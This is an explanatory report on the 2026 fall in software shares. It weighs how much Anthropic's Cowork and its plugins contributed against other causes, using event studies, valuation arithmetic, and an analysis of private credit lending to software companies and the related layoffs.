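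Software companies' managers sent mixed signals. Salesforce raised its limit for share buybacks to $50 billion because, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in February, "these are some low prices". It reportedly planned to borrow up to $25 billion to buy the shares. But executives' purchases of software shares with their own money, which had reached $30.9 million in December, the most in nearly two years, slowed sharply in January and February, when the shares were much cheaper.

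### How cheap did software shares become?

Software shares were losing their high valuations well before Cowork launched. At the end of 2021, investors valued software shares considerably more highly than the technology sector as a whole. Avalos and colleagues found that this premium began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and had become a discount by the end of 2025.

S&P's index of North American software companies shows the steepest part of the decline. It traded at almost 40 times expected profit in July 2025, fell below 20 for the first time in early February 2026, and stood at about 21 in mid-April, just after share prices reached their low. Rising profit forecasts had kept the ratio from falling further.

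| Shares | Date | Price divided by expected profit | Ten-year average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American software index | July 2025 | Almost 40 | 34 | Advisor Perspectives |
| North American software index | Early February 2026 | Below 20 | 34 | Advisor Perspectives |
| Goldman Sachs software basket | March 2026 | 22 | 52 | Advisor Perspectives |
| Microsoft | March 2026 | 22 | 27 | Advisor Perspectives |
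| North American software index | Mid-April 2026 | About 21 | 34 | Advisor Perspectives |
| Salesforce | Mid-April 2026 | Below 13 | 45 | Advisor Perspectives |
| Adobe | Mid-April 2026 | Below 10 | 30 | Advisor Perspectives |
| US software index | 8 October 2026 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 中财网 |

Shares at such high prices are extremely sensitive to changes in expected growth, so a fall from 40 to 21 need not mean a complete loss of faith. In the formula, r is only 2.5 points above g when the value is 40 times C, and about 4.8 points above it at 21 times C. Investors therefore had to lower their expected growth by about 2.3 points, hardly more than in the first example, for the shares to lose nearly half their value.

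The ten-year averages that several of the optimists relied on are a poor guide to a fair price. They make the shares look like bargains partly because they include 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were close to zero and investors accepted low returns. Growth has also slowed. Among 172 listed software companies that Candy and Harrison examined, median revenue growth was 13% in the year to June 2026, down from 29% earlier in the decade. Slower growth would have lowered valuations even without AI agents.

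Candy and Harrison divide each company's total value, including its debts but not its cash, by its revenue. The median ratio fell from 5.5 in 2025 to 3.7 in mid-2026, below the level that followed the interest rate rises of 2022. By then, companies that sell applications to office workers and other users were worth 3.3 times revenue, compared with 8.2 times for those that sell the underlying infrastructure. Security companies stayed at 6.8, while makers of software for a single industry fell from 7.7 to 4.6.

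Most of the later recovery came from higher valuations. According to 中财网, the median price of 49 software companies rose 45% between the end of June and early October, while the ratio of price to expected profit rose 32% and expected profit per share rose only 8%. 财联社 reported that George Webb, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote during this rally that the risk of disruption remained, but resilient profits and a wider choice of AI models had improved the outlook. Unconfirmed reports that the investment firm Silver Lake was in talks to buy Workday also encouraged investors who thought the fear had gone too far, because a buyer of the whole company would depend for years on the cash it generated.

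Security stocks rose 58% and infrastructure stocks 51%, compared with 40% for makers of business applications and 36% for makers of software for single industries. Security and infrastructure companies also reported faster revenue growth and wider margins. Investors had become more hopeful about all four groups, but they paid most for companies where AI was already adding to sales.

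## How much of the fall did Cowork cause?

Cowork and its plugins probably caused less than half of software shares' losses up to early February 2026. Many headlines implied a much larger share. *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) traced the panic to the plugins, and *Anthropic's new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks* (Gold and Towfighi) said they had sent the shares "into a spiral". Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) linked the plugins to a loss of about $1 trillion since 28 January, although Anthropic did not release them until 30 January.

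### The decline before the launch

Software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements article *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026). Cowork did not exist for most of that time. The article attributes the fall to worries about AI in general and doesn't name a product.

In early February, Hedgeweek (2026) reported that the software fund IGV was down more than 21% for the year, including 8% that week, and was roughly 30% below its September 2025 peak. If the peak is 100, the fund stood at about 70 and must have started the year at about 89, so it had lost about 11 of those 30 points before January. Its losses for the launch week and for January as a whole give a rough split of the other 19 points.

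| Period | Points lost (September peak = 100) | Main news about software |
|---|---|---|
| September peak to 31 December | 11 | |
| 1 to 9 January | Less than 1 | |
| 12 to 16 January | 6 | Launch of Cowork |
| 19 to 30 January | 7 | Results from Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow |
| First days of February | 6 | Reaction to the plugins |

If Cowork caused the whole loss of the launch week and the plugins caused the whole loss in February, together they would explain 12 of the 30 points, or 40%. That estimate is too high for those weeks, because other news also moved prices. But some investors may have heard about Cowork late and sold in the second half of January. About 4 of the 7 points lost then came on 29 January, when Microsoft's results disappointed investors. Cowork might also have caused the other 3 or so.

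The US software index lost 25% between 12 January, the day Cowork launched, and 23 February. Starting the count on launch day makes Cowork look more important, because only losses after the launch are included.

Traders had also been betting against software for months. They do this by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The proportion of a company's shares out on loan is therefore a rough measure of how many traders expect the price to fall. For North American software companies, it rose by about a third before Cowork came out, from 0.6% to 0.65% in the summer of 2025 to about 0.85% at the end of December, according to *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026). By 20 January it had risen another 40%, to 1.2%. Chessum considers agents, and Cowork in particular, the main reason for the fall in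 prices.

Fear of AI probably also caused some of the autumn decline. Software stocks had been losing their high valuations since ChatGPT came out, and The Decoder wrote in January that Cowork seemed to have "reignited" existing fears. AI as a whole may therefore have caused much more of the fall than Cowork did.

### Why did the worst selling come two days late?

The heaviest selling came two trading days after Anthropic released the plugins. Traders usually react to important news within minutes, so the delay might suggest that something else caused the selling. Babypips, a website that teaches people to trade, argued that investors were reacting to headlines about the plugins rather than the plugins themselves.

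Investors have been slow to react to an AI release before. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares how investors responded to two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had begun to circulate. Nvidia then fell 17%. Eighteen months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and investors reacted almost immediately.

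The plugins were more like R1 in that their importance wasn't obvious from a short announcement, and people needed time to try them and tell others. A delay of two trading days is therefore no reason to dismiss them as a cause.

But anyone who starts with a sharp fall and looks back a few days for an AI announcement will nearly always find one. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, chose the dates for each model from market commentary about when prices had moved, and admits that their exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The timing of the plugins is persuasive only if the companies that fell were the ones the plugins could hurt.

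### Did the right companies fall?

The S&P 500 lost 1.5% after each of the Chinese releases, but different companies lost the most. After R1, the worst losses were among companies that supply computing power. After Kimi K3, Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga concludes that investors saw R1, which was unusually cheap, as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost about as much as other leading models, so it mainly looked like a new competitor to other AI developers.

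The same approach works well for 3 February, when three companies in the legal business, RELX, Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, fell roughly four to five times as far as the US software index. Anthropic's legal plugin explains why they fell so much further, which a general dislike of software doesn't.

The launch week's losses are also consistent with investors fearing AI agents. Intuit, Salesforce and Adobe, which all depend heavily on subscriptions, fell much further than IGV. In *Software stocks tumble as investors hit AI panic button*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO similarly expected the most pressure on tools whose revenue depends on the number of employees using them, such as customer databases and helpdesk software.

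The plugins explain much less of the share price falls at the best-known SaaS companies. Salesforce and ServiceNow each fell about 7% on 3 February, and were then down 26% and 28% for the year, according to CNBC (2026). Salesforce must have been down about 20% before the reaction to the plugins, and ServiceNow about 23%, which is around four fifths of each stock's decline for the year.

The software rally on 24 February is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's announcements moved prices. Shares rose that day after Anthropic presented its partnerships with software companies, including Salesforce and Thomson Reuters. Fintool (2026) quoted Adam Crisafulli, an analyst at Vital Knowledge, as saying the event was about "PARTNERSHIPS, not displacement". Investors had sold these shares when Anthropic looked like a competitor, and they bought some back when it looked like a supplier. Unrelated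 news is unlikely to have caused both moves.

### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share. They first look at a period before the news and estimate how the share usually moves with a benchmark, such as an index of the whole market. They then use that relation to predict the share's return on each day around the event. The difference between the actual and predicted return is the abnormal return:

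abnormal return = actual return - (a + b × benchmark return)

Here b is how much the share usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%, and a is the share's average daily return when the benchmark doesn't move. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

The example below uses a share with a = 0 and b = 1.2. Its daily returns add up to a 9% loss over three days, of which 6.6 percentage points are abnormal.

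| Day | Benchmark | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | -1% | -1.2% | -2% | -0.8% |
| Event | -2% | -2.4% | -7% | -4.6% |
| After the event | +1% | +1.2% | 0% | -1.2% |
| Total | | | | -6.6% |

The share didn't fall on the last day, but its abnormal return was negative because the benchmark rose and the share did not rise with it.

The same reasoning gives a crude estimate for software. Between the start of the year and 6 February, the broad American market was flat, while an index of North American software companies fell by more than 20%. Because the benchmark return was close to zero, the value of b hardly matters. Nearly the whole fall was abnormal, so a weak stock market can't explain it.

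But Cowork, the plugins, a new Claude model and many companies' results all came out in that period, and the calculation can't separate their effects. This is why researchers usually look at only a few days around each event. A short period excludes more unrelated news, but it also misses trades by investors who acted early on rumours or took a week to react.

### What have event studies found?

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) used this method to study some of Anthropic's announcements. Gong, a researcher at University College London, wanted to know what happens to companies that maintain old computer systems when AI makes those systems easier to replace. The study covers 31 companies. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old systems. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may still use such systems, and the remaining seven are large technology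 companies used as the benchmark.

Gong looked at three dates and measured the abnormal returns from the trading day before each one to the day after.

| Date | Anthropic's news | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Online talk on using Claude Code in service businesses | -2.22% | -0.97% |
| 24 February | Aftermath of the COBOL blog post | -6.39% | -2.61% |
| 5 March | Report on AI and jobs | -0.04% | -3.06% |

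Most of the 6.39% loss that looks like a reaction to 24 February came the day before. The service companies' abnormal return is only -0.92% if the count starts on 24 February, so about 5.5 of the 6.4 points came on 23 February, when IBM's shares fell 13.2%. IBM is one of eight companies in the group, so its fall alone lowered the group's average by about 1.6 points, before any adjustment for the benchmark.

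The remaining 0.92% may not reflect bad news. Software shares rallied on 24 February, and the benchmark contains several of them. IBM rose 2.8% that day, according to Fintool. As in the example, a share can have a negative abnormal return just because the benchmark did better.

The financial companies' loss has a similar problem. It also came on 23 February, the day after Citrini published its memo. American Express and Capital One, both in the group of 16, together lowered the group's average by a full point that day, again before adjusting for the benchmark, and their losses had little to do with old bank computers.

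Gong also counted how often each company used words such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" in its official filings. Companies that used them more did not fall measurably further once Gong accounted for their line of business. Service companies fell 2.6 points further than otherwise similar companies, but that result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard calculation treats the 31 companies as independent even though the same news hit them on the same day. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory.

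The biggest obstacle to applying Gong's study to the software selloff is its benchmark, which consists of Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake. Gong compares these seven companies with themselves, so their average abnormal return is always zero. If all seven had lost 10% in a day, the study would have recorded no abnormal loss for them as a group. The benchmark is reasonable for comparing IBM with other technology companies, but it can't measure a fall in software shares.

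Gong estimated the "usual" relation using data from about 120 to 20 trading days before each event. For the 24 February event, that period runs until late January, so it includes Cowork's launch week and some of the selloff.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied many more events. They measured the weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. They then estimated how closely each American share followed that growth, and compared the fifth that followed it most closely with the fifth that followed it least.

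Across 29 model releases by leading AI developers, the first group beat the second by an average of 1.7 percentage points between the release day and five trading days later. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices, such as company size and recent performance, reduced the gap to 0.9 points, which was only weakly significant. Part of the movement came before the releases, perhaps because investors had heard rumours or expected them.

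These effects are small next to IGV's 6.4% loss in the week Cowork launched. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that either Cowork was an unusual release or something else added to the losses.

The researchers' list contains AI models, not products built on them, so it leaves out Cowork and the plugins. The closest event on the list is the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Their measure also doesn't identify the companies an agent might replace. The S&P 500 company with the highest score is AppLovin, a software company that helps app developers advertise, and the chipmaker AMD is near the bottom. The average for technology companies is close to zero because strongly positive scores for chipmakers and AI suppliers offset negative ones elsewhere in the sector.

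Borri and colleagues also found that the first group beat the second by 0.60 percentage points a week over the whole period. When they left out the weeks with major releases, the gap was still 0.34 points, more than half as large. This suggests that investors change their minds about AI gradually as well as in response to big announcements. The slow decline of software shares from the autumn fits that pattern.

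None of the three papers measures how software shares responded to Cowork on 12 January or to the plugins on 3 February. Another researcher could measure this by comparing the shares with the S&P 500. But companies were also reporting results during this period, which would make the effect of either release hard to isolate, especially for Microsoft.

### Results, interest rates and short sellers

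Weak results are a good explanation for one day of the selloff, 29 January. Microsoft alone accounted for well over half of the value that the US software index lost that day, and its shareholders' worries about cloud growth and the cost of AI could have arisen without Cowork.

Company results explain the falls on the other days poorly. Chessum notes that most software companies reported growing revenue and met or beat profit forecasts. ServiceNow did both, and its shares still fell. A fall after results can also reflect an existing fear: if investors think agents will eventually replace a product, they may sell even after an ordinary quarter.

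Interest rates would have had to rise a great deal to cause January's fall. The company in the earlier example is worth 20 times its annual cash, and its investors require a 9% return and expect 4% growth. For its value to drop 15%, as IGV did in January, the required return would have to rise to almost 9.9%. Such a jump in one month would also have hurt other companies whose profits lie far in the future. Yet the S&P 500 set a record in early February, and Chessum found that investors were moving money from software into makers of chips and memory. Rates may have made the fall slightly worse, but they can't explain why it was so concentrated in software.

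High valuations made any bad news more damaging. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 February that Deutsche Bank had told clients investors should have expected the reckoning because they had perhaps been too optimistic. In the same formula, a one-percentage-point drop in expected growth takes 17% off a share priced at 20 times annual cash, but 29% off one priced at 40 times. Valuations therefore help explain the size of the losses, but not why they came in January and February.

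From 30 January to 5 February, short sales outpaced purchases by about two to one, according to Goldman Sachs data in Kumaresan's *AI Fear Trade?* (2026). The value of new bets against individual companies was the highest since 2016. By then short sellers had made $24 billion on software in 2026, while the industry had lost $1 trillion in value, according to CNBC's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026).

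The $24 billion is only 2.4% of the $1 trillion, so ordinary shareholders bore nearly all of the losses. Short selling could still have mattered, because a small number of trades can move a price when few people want to buy. But sources at two large funds told CNBC that the short sellers focused on companies selling basic automation services that AI tools could easily copy. These traders were acting on the fear of AI, so their sales are not a separate cause.

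Automatic selling is a better rival explanation. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites JPMorgan's Mark Murphy, who described traders selling whole baskets of shares and funds cutting their positions according to fixed rules. When investors leave a fund such as IGV, somebody may have to sell shares in every company it holds, including those that AI is helping. This could explain why Snowflake fell with the other stocks. IGV had its busiest trading day in 25 years during the selloff.

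If forced selling had been the main cause, though, prices should have recovered once it stopped. IGV recovered a little on 6 February but was lower still in April. Forced selling probably deepened the losses on the worst days without determining where prices settled.

Other AI news came out in the same week as the plugins. OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for companies that want to use agents, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that Thursday. Alphabet said it would spend more on AI than investors had expected, and the chip designer Arm gave a disappointing forecast. The plugins are therefore a good explanation for Tuesday's losses but a weaker one for those at the end of the week.

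There is no precise way to subtract these causes from the 12 points in the table. Good news may also have held prices up, making Cowork's effect look smaller than it was. Taboga makes this point about the Chinese models, where unrelated news may have added to the losses or hidden some of them. The 40% is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Did investors panic over a few text files?

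Babypips criticized the selloff. The legal plugin was only about 2,500 lines of instructions, and it reviewed contracts using a method that in-house lawyers already used. Fund managers could have read it in ten minutes before selling billions of dollars of shares, and a competent developer could have copied it in an afternoon.

The Babypips article compared the selloff to the panic over DeepSeek, when investors weighed the $5.6 million cost of one final training run against the tens of billions that American companies were spending on data centres and research. Shares recovered from that panic within weeks, and Babypips expected software shares to rebound sharply too, but they reached their low two months later. Babypips was also selling subscriptions to its list of software shares that AI would not harm.

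Software companies should be more worried because the plugin was easy to copy, even though its 2,500 lines of text could not replace Thomson Reuters' legal library. If anyone can write a decent contract reviewer in an afternoon and run it on any AI model, a law department has good reason to question a licence that costs $15,000 to $20,000 a year per user, Babypips' figure for legal software. The vendor could lose that revenue even if Anthropic earns little from the plugin.

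The usual reply is that the important news was Anthropic's change of business. Legal software companies had been building products on models bought from developers such as Anthropic, and now one of those developers was offering a product directly to their customers. Babypips accepts that this threat is real. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that investors took the four-paragraph announcement seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had changed how people write software over the previous year. Anthropic released 12 more legal plugins in May, so investors who expected it to go further into legal work were right.

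This reply is most convincing for the legal publishers. Anthropic had already entered the office software market by launching Cowork on 12 January, and investors had sold Salesforce and Intuit shares that week. The plugins showed which professions Anthropic was targeting, which was mostly new information for companies such as RELX. It was less of a surprise for Salesforce's shareholders, although one plugin was for sales work.

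Investors also reacted strongly to companies with far less influence than Anthropic, such as the former karaoke company whose announcement sank freight shares nine days later. Anthropic's reputation can't explain that reaction, and by then many investors were evidently looking for a reason to sell. In *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, Olson (2026) said much the same about the plugins, arguing that specialist legal products from Harvey and Legora were better but that investors used Anthropic's announcement to get out of "positions they were already nervous about".

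If Anthropic had never released the plugins, some of the same investors would probably have sold a few days later, after OpenAI launched Frontier or Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Salesforce and ServiceNow might have ended February at about the same prices. The legal publishers would probably have done better, since neither release was aimed specifically at lawyers.

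## Did the damage reach the lenders behind software companies?

In 2026 investors tried to withdraw record sums from private credit funds, partly because they feared that AI would ruin the software companies the funds had lent to. Most of those companies kept up their payments. By December the withdrawals were slowing, but lenders had become reluctant to make new software loans, and many existing loans fall due in 2028 and 2029.

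### Why funds lent so much to software companies

Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies. Software companies looked like ideal borrowers because their subscriptions brought in steady revenue and their customers found it hard to leave. In 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, private equity firms (which buy companies largely with borrowed money) bought many software companies while credit funds had a lot of new cash to lend. *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) describes loans based on recurring revenue, which companies could get even if they made little or no profit.

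Loans to SaaS companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct loans, according to the March article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Most private credit funds don't have to publish what they own, but American business development companies (BDCs), which lend to small and mid-sized firms, must disclose every loan each quarter. BDCs make about a fifth of direct loans in the United States. Avalos and colleagues found in their July study for the BIS that BDCs had lent around $115 billion to software companies, a fifth of their total lending.

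These borrowers are mostly mid-sized companies, unlike Salesforce or Adobe, and about three quarters of the money went to makers of productivity, workflow and automation tools. The lenders were therefore exposed mainly to the products that AI threatens most directly, and they had no stake in Microsoft's cloud business to offset that risk.

### How lost subscriptions become missed payments

Suppose the vendor in the earlier example has $100 million of revenue, $20 million of profit before interest, and a $120 million loan. BDCs usually charge a spread of 4 to 5 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate. With the benchmark near 4%, the vendor might pay 9%, or $10.8 million a year. If it loses a tenth of its subscriptions, its profit falls to $12.5 million, as before, which still covers the interest. If it loses much more than 12% of its revenue, its profit no longer does. When the benchmark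 was near zero, the same loan would have cost about $6 million a year, and the vendor could have lost almost 19% of its revenue and still covered the interest.

The vendor can lay off staff, or its owner can put in more money. If neither is enough, lenders still get paid before shareholders. A company that was worth $300 million could lose half its value and still sell for enough to repay the $120 million it owes.

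Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to worry about profits more than ten years away, because a loan might last only seven. But companies like this usually repay a large loan by taking out a new one, and the new lender has to be confident about the company's prospects for the following seven years. If fear of AI agents deters new lenders, a vendor could default in 2028 even if it has lost almost no customers.

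### Do the two BIS studies disagree?

The March article found that lenders' share prices had already fallen because of their software loans. BDC shares fell by about 10% on average between October 2025 and February 2026, and since October BDCs with high exposure to software had done around 5 percentage points worse than those with low exposure. BDC shares also fell further below the reported value of the loans behind them, perhaps because investors doubted that value.

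Four months later, Avalos and colleagues compared the share prices of BDCs with their dividends. BDCs with a lot of software loans traded at about the same price-to-dividend ratio as those with few. BDCs also had not charged software companies a higher spread than other borrowers.

The two findings about shares are compatible because price falls and price-to-dividend ratios measure different things. If two BDCs trade at 10 times their dividends and one falls by 12% and the other by 7%, their ratios drop to 8.8 and 9.3. That gap is hard to detect when ratios vary widely between lenders, and Avalos and colleagues had only 17 lenders in each group. If the first BDC also cuts its dividend by 5%, the gap almost disappears, even though its shareholders are worse off.

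The July study also sorted the BDCs by how much they had lent to software companies in 2020. A BDC that made most of its software loans in the boom of 2021 could easily have been in the low-exposure group. The March result is therefore the better guide to how shareholders reacted to the selloff. It fits with *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?*, in which Fillat, Shen and Wang (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that BDC shares lost about 20% relative to the S&P 500 between early 2025 and mid-2026. The researchers thought the most recent worry behind the decline was what AI might do to borrowers.

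The loan data behind the finding about spreads end in December 2025, before Anthropic released Cowork, which makes the finding less reassuring. Lenders were competing hard at the time, and Fillat and colleagues found that spreads had narrowed by about a percentage point in two years. Avalos and colleagues say that BDCs may pick equally safe borrowers in every industry, but also that competition may have made lenders careless.

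Lenders have since become choosier. Software's share of the money lent directly to companies owned by private equity firms fell from 22% in 2025 to 15% in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Vukelj, who says the launch of Cowork set off the change. Some borrowers now pay more. Calero, which makes expense management software, got a $350 million loan at 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark. But Highspot and Seismic, two merging companies whose software helps salespeople, paid only 4.75 points above it, so lenders had not turned against every product an agent might copy.

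### Few missed payments, but more unpaid interest

Less than 1% of BDCs' software loans were behind on payments at the end of 2025, a smaller share than for their other loans. That figure can leave out borrowers that are short of cash, because an arrangement called payment in kind (PIK) lets them add interest to their debt instead of paying it. If the vendor in the example did this with all its interest for three years, its debt would grow from $120 million to about $155 million without a missed payment.

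Fillat and colleagues found that the share of BDC loans with some PIK interest rose from roughly 6% in early 2022 to 10% in early 2026. Semafor's *Cash-strapped borrowers turn to scrip* (2026), which cites the same research, reports that PIK use among software companies doubled to 13% between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Avalos and colleagues also looked at PIK, but thought software borrowers were under less strain than others. One extra quarter of data is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, but the studies may also define PIK use or software companies differently.

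PIK isn't always a bad sign, since a growing company may want to save its cash for an acquisition. In *PitchBook’s Lukatsky on Where Cracks Are Appearing in Private Credit*, Marina Lukatsky, who leads credit research at the data company PitchBook, told Lauricella that the share of loans with PIK was fairly stable over the year. However, funds were lowering their valuations of those loans, many of which were to software companies.

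Cowork can't have caused most of the rise in PIK, which began years earlier and affected nearly every industry. In construction, the PIK share rose from under 5% to nearly 20%. Higher interest rates are a better explanation. MSCI's *Stress in Private Credit Is Broader than Tech* (2026) also shows trouble before the launch. In the third quarter of 2025, funds valued 6.1% of their loans to IT companies at less than 80 cents on the dollar, a five-year high, and the share then eased.

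Software borrowers may have come under more stress in early 2026. Lukatsky said that at the end of 2025 more service companies than software companies were under pressure. By the end of March, software companies were the largest group among roughly 538 stressed borrowers, out of about 5,000 in BDC portfolios, according to Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending*. But software is the largest industry in private credit, and a fall in a loan's value counted as a sign of stress. A fund manager who marked down a loan after reading about Cowork would have added to the count even if the borrower's business was unchanged.

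Those values are partly guesswork, because private loans rarely trade and BDCs rely on their own models. On average, BDCs still valued their loans at close to what they had paid. Traded loans to larger software companies were priced at about 86 cents on the dollar in the summer. If BDCs' software loans were worth the same, a fund with a fifth of its money in software would have to mark down the total value of its portfolio by almost 3%.

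### Shared borrowers and investors who want to leave

About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. When a borrower is shared this way, its default is a small loss for each lender, but several defaults at once would hurt many BDCs in the same quarter. The biggest losses would fall on a few BDCs, since the five largest lenders hold about 37% of the software loans and the ten largest hold more than half.

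But BDCs borrow much less than banks, and most of their loans give them first claim on the borrower's assets. Suppose a BDC has $200 million of loans, half financed by borrowing, and a fifth of the loans are to software companies. If a quarter of those software loans default and the BDC recovers half the money, it loses $5 million, or 5% of its shareholders' investment. The banks that lent to the BDC lose nothing. Large banks' commitments to BDCs are less than 2% of the banks' core capital, so Fillat and colleagues think even severe losses at BDCs would not threaten the banks.

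Withdrawals are a more immediate danger. About a quarter of BDC software loans belong to non-traded BDCs, whose investors can ask for their money back every three months. Investors in listed BDCs can only sell their shares to someone else. Non-traded funds typically pay out no more than 5% of their assets each time, which still adds up to almost a fifth in a year. Avalos and colleagues cite research showing that cash and loan repayments usually can't cover repeated withdrawals on that scale. The fund then has to borrow or sell loans.

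An investor who thinks a fund overvalues its loans has a good reason to leave early, because the fund pays departing investors at its own valuation and those who stay bear any later loss. But such funds were still a moderate part of the market in April, when the IMF called private credit a growing but possibly less urgent weakness in the financial system.

### Defaults and withdrawals since July

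Default rates have risen since the July study, though mostly outside software. In March, Morgan Stanley predicted that AI's disruption of software would push defaults on direct loans to 8%, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026). Randall (2026) reported in *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* that the rating agency Fitch's default rate for private credit had reached a record 6%. However, the bad loans at the largest funds were mainly to healthcare companies and businesses sensitive to the oil price.

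The investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that the share of loaned money in default rose from 0.8% in the second quarter to 1.5% in the third. About 98% of the increase came from companies that broke a covenant, a promise in the loan contract such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of profit. Lenders often resolve this by changing the loan's terms, without taking a loss. Healthcare companies again had the highest default rate, followed by consumer companies (Noto, 2026, *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*).

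| Measure | Period | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDC software loans behind on payments | End of 2025 | Under 1% | Avalos and colleagues |
| Fitch's private credit default rate | To the second quarter of 2026 | 6% | Randall |
| Defaulted loans at Blue Owl's flagship fund | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.8% | Randall |
| Houlihan Lokey, share of money lent | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | Noto |
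| Houlihan Lokey, share of borrowers | Third quarter of 2026 | 3.7% | Noto |

The rates differ so much partly because some count only missed payments, while others include any sign that the lender had to make concessions. Morningstar's *Private credit defaults accelerating, led by distressed exchanges* (2026) reported that 94% of one rating agency's downgrades to default in the year to February involved changed loan terms for struggling borrowers, such as deferred interest.

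The best recent figures for software alone come from a fund run by Blue Owl, a large private credit manager. In October KSL's *Private credit roundup* reported that Blue Owl Technology Finance had stopped counting interest on software loans that made up 0.6% of its portfolio at cost but 0.1% at current value. Few loans had gone bad, but the fund expected to lose most of the money on those that had. Its typical borrower's revenue growth and cash margin had been steady for four quarters, which would be unlikely if customers were cancelling subscriptions in large numbers.

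Blue Owl also had some of the heaviest withdrawal requests. Investors asked to withdraw a record $5.4 billion from two of its non-traded funds in the first quarter, $4.7 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third. At the larger fund, requests fell from 18.8% of shares to 16.8%. At Blue Owl Technology Income, which holds many software loans, they rose slightly, from 38.1% to 39%. KSL's *Blue Owl flagship fund withdrawal requests slow as private credit turmoil eases* reported requests of 10% to 17% at the largest managers of such funds. Fear about software probably explains part of the difference, but the technology fund also had an unusually concentrated group of investors, many of them in Asia.

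These percentages overstate new demand, because investors who receive only part of their money ask again for the rest. If all the unmet requests at the larger fund in the second quarter had been resubmitted, they would have made up about 14.5 of the 16.8 percentage points requested in the third quarter.

Blackstone's private credit fund, the largest of this kind, expected withdrawal requests of $3.7 billion in the fourth quarter, or 9% of its shares, according to 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026). That was 13% less than in the third quarter, and the fund planned to meet about 55% of the requests. Sales of new shares were still weak, according to 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026). But pension funds and other institutions kept investing, and private credit funds as a whole raised $119 billion in the second quarter.

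Prices of traded software loans recovered for a while in 2026 and then fell again. By late November, buyers could earn more than 13% a year if the borrowers paid in full, up from around 9% early in the year, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). Software companies must repay $65 billion of such loans in 2028 and 2029, and about $45 billion of that is rated B- or lower, which marks a risky borrower.

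At 13%, the vendor in the example would owe $15.6 million a year in interest. It could pay that from its original profit of $20 million, but not from the $12.5 million left after losing a tenth of its subscriptions. Private lenders have charged less than 13%, as Calero's loan shows, but some companies have had trouble finding a new lender at all. The security company Sophos held talks about a private loan but didn't reach a deal, and in the autumn its existing lenders agreed to wait longer for repayment. Proofpoint, another security company, had postponed repayment of a $4.3 billion loan in July. Blue Owl's managers expect stronger borrowers to get similar extensions on tighter terms. Weaker ones may have to pay down much of their debt, or their owners may have to sell the companies or hand them over to the lenders.

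## Did the selloff and the layoffs of early 2026 have the same cause?

Technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs while investors were selling software shares, and some newspapers blamed AI agents for both. Many investors and some managers expected agents to do a growing share of office work. That expectation contributed to both the selloff and the layoffs, but it explains less of the layoffs. Amazon, which made the quarter's largest technology layoffs, had begun them in October 2025, three months before Anthropic released Cowork, and said it was cutting jobs to reduce bureaucracy.

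### What newspapers reported in February

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Offensive Has Begun* (2026), published in South Korea in mid-February, called Cowork "a starting gun for full-scale restructuring at tech companies". It cited Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks tech job cuts, which had counted 24,818 layoffs at 27 companies in January, compared with 2,537 at 32 companies a year earlier. It also described a post in which an Amazon employee wrote that, with AI, two people were now supposed to do the work of ten.

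Amazon accounts for about 16,000 of the January layoffs. The other 26 companies cut roughly 8,800 jobs, which is less than the monthly average of 10,350 for 2025. The increase looks tenfold mainly because of Amazon and because January 2025 was unusually quiet. The timing doesn't fit a shared cause well either, because companies that laid people off in January had probably decided to do so before Cowork came out.

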